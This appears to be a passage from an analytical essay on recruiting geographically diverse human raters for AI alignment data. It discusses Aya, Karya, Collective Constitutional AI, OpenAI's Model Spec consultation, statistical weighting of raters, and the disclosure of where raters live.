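Aya, a project of the Canadian company Cohere's research group, shows how widely annotators can be recruited without paying them. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The volunteers wrote prompts and answers in their own languages, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. They earned points on a public leaderboard, and the organisers sent gifts to the most committed. The project produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages.

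Volunteers still needed an account to sign in, and at first the site accepted only Discord accounts. Discord, a chat service, was blocked or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google. Almost half of the users visited on a mobile browser and would have found a site designed only for desktop computers difficult to use.

Other obstacles were harder to remove. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Power cuts interrupted meetings. The organisers couldn't get gifts to volunteers in Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

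Participation was also very uneven, so opening a project to people worldwide doesn't make its participants representative of the world's population. India had 346 users, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. About 68 per cent of users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

*Aya Model* (2024) describes a released multilingual model trained partly on the Aya volunteers' answers, although its developers had to leave out those in Wolof, a West African language. The model learned by imitating these answers, so Aya is better evidence about recruitment than about preference data.

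Companies probably should not copy Aya's use of unpaid volunteers, either. *Building Better* (2024), a paper on creating data for languages that have little of it, argues that companies and laboratories that rely on communities for annotation should pay them fairly, for example under binding contracts. But paying Aya's volunteers would have brought back the payment barriers that the project avoided.

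Former Microsoft researchers launched Karya, an Indian organisation, in 2021. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) reports that Karya pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage for data work, offers them ownership and royalties, and has trained more than 20,000 workers. TIME put the rate at about $5 an hour in 2023, less than a third of the $16 minimum that Anthropic says it sets for its suppliers. A laboratory could therefore pay far above local wages in rural India and still spend less than it does elsewhere. Much of Karya's work has been recording speech in Indian languages, and there is no public evidence that this work has changed the preferences of a deployed chatbot.

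Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for written principles instead of comparisons. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this condition because pilots without it attracted more spam, but it also excluded people who knew little about AI.

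Participants voted on short statements, such as that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that agreed. If everyone in group A agreed and 70 per cent of group B did, the score would be:

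1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70

The cut-off was about 0.72, so this statement would have failed despite having a large majority in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form an opinion group, but smaller minorities can be overruled. Suppose people from one region make up a fifth of group B and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 and passes. In a worldwide version, participants from a small country could easily be outvoted this way.

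The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. Raters hired through Surge AI found little difference between the two models in helpfulness or harmlessness. Those raters, like the participants, lived in the United States, so the experiment widened participation only within one country.

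The public process had little effect on a deployed model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with the models in March 2024, says that most of Claude's principles were still those published in 2023. Anthropic had added one principle from the public process, on understanding and being accessible to people with disabilities, and credits it with reducing stereotypes. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company later replaced the 2023 constitution altogether. The new document, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, sets out the company's own intentions and is the final authority on its vision for Claude.

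OpenAI's 2025 consultation on its Model Spec involved more countries. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which left an average of roughly 37 people for each of the other 18 countries, too few to say much about any one of them. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how it found the participants or what it paid them.

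Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, so OpenAI's consultation produced about 30,000 to 120,000 comparisons from people in several countries. That is roughly the scale of an early training dataset, since Anthropic's 2022 dataset had 160,000. Some participants lived in Kenya, where Scale AI had closed Remotasks the year before.

OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent is an average, so agreement could be much lower in some countries. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it applied the Spec.

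OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't check the final wording with participants. Still, the Model Spec guides deployed models, so even a small change to it can affect many users. OpenAI has since said, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

These projects are evidence that laboratories can reach people outside the usual platforms. They are weaker evidence that wider recruitment changes models, because Anthropic and OpenAI still decided which suggestions to use. Little public information is available about the projects' total cost.

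### What weighting can fix

A laboratory with too few raters from one group can give those raters' judgments more weight. Suppose it has 900 raters from group 1 and 100 from group 2, and wants the groups to have equal influence. It can give each group 1 rater a weight of 0.556 and each group 2 rater a weight of 5, so that each group's weights total about 500. During training, it would multiply the penalty for each judgment by the rater's weight.

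Weighting can change which answer wins. If 70 per cent of group 1 but only 20 per cent of group 2 prefer answer A, as in the earlier example of pooling, A gets 65 per cent of the judgments before weighting and 45 per cent after.

The weighted result is less precise, because it depends heavily on 100 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of equally weighted raters who would provide the same precision:

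effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

(900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5)² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 1,000,000 / 2,778 ≈ 360

The laboratory has paid 1,000 raters but got only the precision of 360 equally weighted ones. It could have got the same precision by hiring 180 people from each group. For a result near 50 per cent, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 equally weighted raters.

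The formula assumes that the raters are independent and that opinions vary about equally in both groups. It doesn't test whether the 100 raters are typical of group 2. If they are all young graduates who read English, a weight of 5 makes their opinions count for more without adding the views of older people in the group.

If group 2 has no raters, weighting cannot help, because there are no ratings to weight. The laboratory could guess the group's preferences from a neighbouring country, a survey or an AI judge, but it would then be relying on that guess instead of the group's own ratings. Weighting can therefore compensate for a platform with few Kenyan raters, but not for one that excludes Kenyans.

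Someone also has to choose the target weights, and there is no statistical way to determine which are right. Weighting by population would give India and China together more than a third of the influence, while weighting by current use of Claude would give the United States about 22 per cent. Weighting countries equally would make one Icelander count as much as thousands of Indians.

### What are raters supposed to contribute?

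A laboratory may not need geographically balanced annotators, depending on why it asks people to judge answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under "extension", they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under "evidence", they provide information about facts or a community's views. Under "authority", they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population.

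InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences, and selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Coyne argues that worries about representation are misplaced in such a project, and that we should expect it to favour raters who resemble the designers. But many of OpenAI's contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi, which doesn't fit that expectation well. With a good enough test and detailed instructions, a company can apparently find people to extend its judgment almost anywhere, and may choose the country based on cost.

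Raters need relevant knowledge to judge facts, wherever they live. Their background matters more for recognising harm, because people may notice dangers to their own community that outsiders miss. For that purpose, Coyne values a wide range of raters more than exact proportions. A few people from each of 50 countries might be more useful than a perfectly representative sample from five.

Measuring a community's preferences normally requires a sample that resembles the community. If a laboratory wants to know what Nigerians find offensive, it needs to ask Nigerians, and removing those who disagree with its researchers would defeat the purpose. It should also keep the percentage of people who gave each answer, not just the majority answer, because disagreement is part of what it is trying to measure.

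Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne argues that raters can have it only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developer probably also has to consent to their authority. A crowdwork platform can't provide such a group just by adding countries, because its workers chose to join and passed its checks. OpenAI's consultation doesn't meet the standard either, because participants had to read English and the company could reject what they wanted. Their answers are better understood as evidence about preferences. Coyne sees Collective Constitutional AI as a mixture of authority and evidence. That description fits the experimental model, but for Claude 3, Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

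The table applies Coyne's recommendations for four kinds of question to the choice of countries.

| Question | Role Coyne recommends | What this implies about countries |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | No balance needed, unless customers' tastes matter |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Expertise matters more than country |
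| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about preferences | Sample the communities concerned |
| Should the model take a stance on who won a disputed election? | Authority | Representative sample of the people affected |

Coyne therefore recommends collecting different kinds of judgment separately, which would make it much cheaper to balance the raters. If a tenth of 100,000 comparisons concerned offence or politics, a laboratory would need a balanced group of raters for only those 10,000, and could choose raters for the rest by skill.

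The recommendation on style is more debatable. Coyne argues that designers are entitled to decide how their product sounds because they own it and have a reputation to protect. That may give them the right to choose, but users everywhere won't necessarily be equally happy with the choice. In Meta's survey, Americans picked the model's default answer far more often than Indians did, and style may be part of the reason. A company that wants Indian customers has a commercial motive to ask them which style they prefer.

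It can also be hard to tell style from values. Some people may think a blunt answer to the nervous presenter differs from a warm one only in tone, while others may find it disrespectful. If a laboratory's own staff sort the questions, they could classify a disagreement between cultures as a matter of style and never ask anyone abroad.

Vague instructions create a similar problem. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but as Coyne points out, raters could interpret this by the company's standards, the community's or their own. Recruiting in more countries could make their interpretations vary more. Coyne also warns that a company may present its raters as independent while keeping most of the control, which makes it look less responsible for the results than it is.

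### Should laboratories disclose where raters live?

Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory's raters suit the role it gives them unless they know where the judgments came from. A useful disclosure would count judgments by country, language and task, and explain how the vendor verified raters' locations. Entry-test pass rates by country would show whether the laboratory's own rules exclude people whom the platform accepts.

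Privacy is a reasonable concern when numbers are small. If Aya had published judgments by country, anyone who knew its only registered user in Kuwait could have identified that person's choices. Laboratories can largely avoid this by grouping countries with few raters, say under 20, into regions. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse their participants' views by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few people spoke for everyone like them. The second concern applies to countries too, but it justifies labelling the figures carefully, not withholding a simple count.

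Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A breakdown could help competitors find good raters, or reveal a vendor that dominates the market in a small country. It could also draw journalists' attention to low pay. Rounded figures published a year late would reduce the first two risks, and an outside auditor could check the exact numbers in confidence. OpenAI has described where its consultation participants lived, which suggests that such information isn't always too sensitive to release.

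The risk of bad publicity is harder to manage, because a laboratory could respond by no longer hiring in poorer countries instead of raising pay there. *Building Better* recommends that papers presenting new datasets include evidence that annotators were paid and treated fairly. Publishing annotators' pay along with their countries would help distinguish a laboratory that hires Kenyans on good terms from one that hires them because they are cheap.
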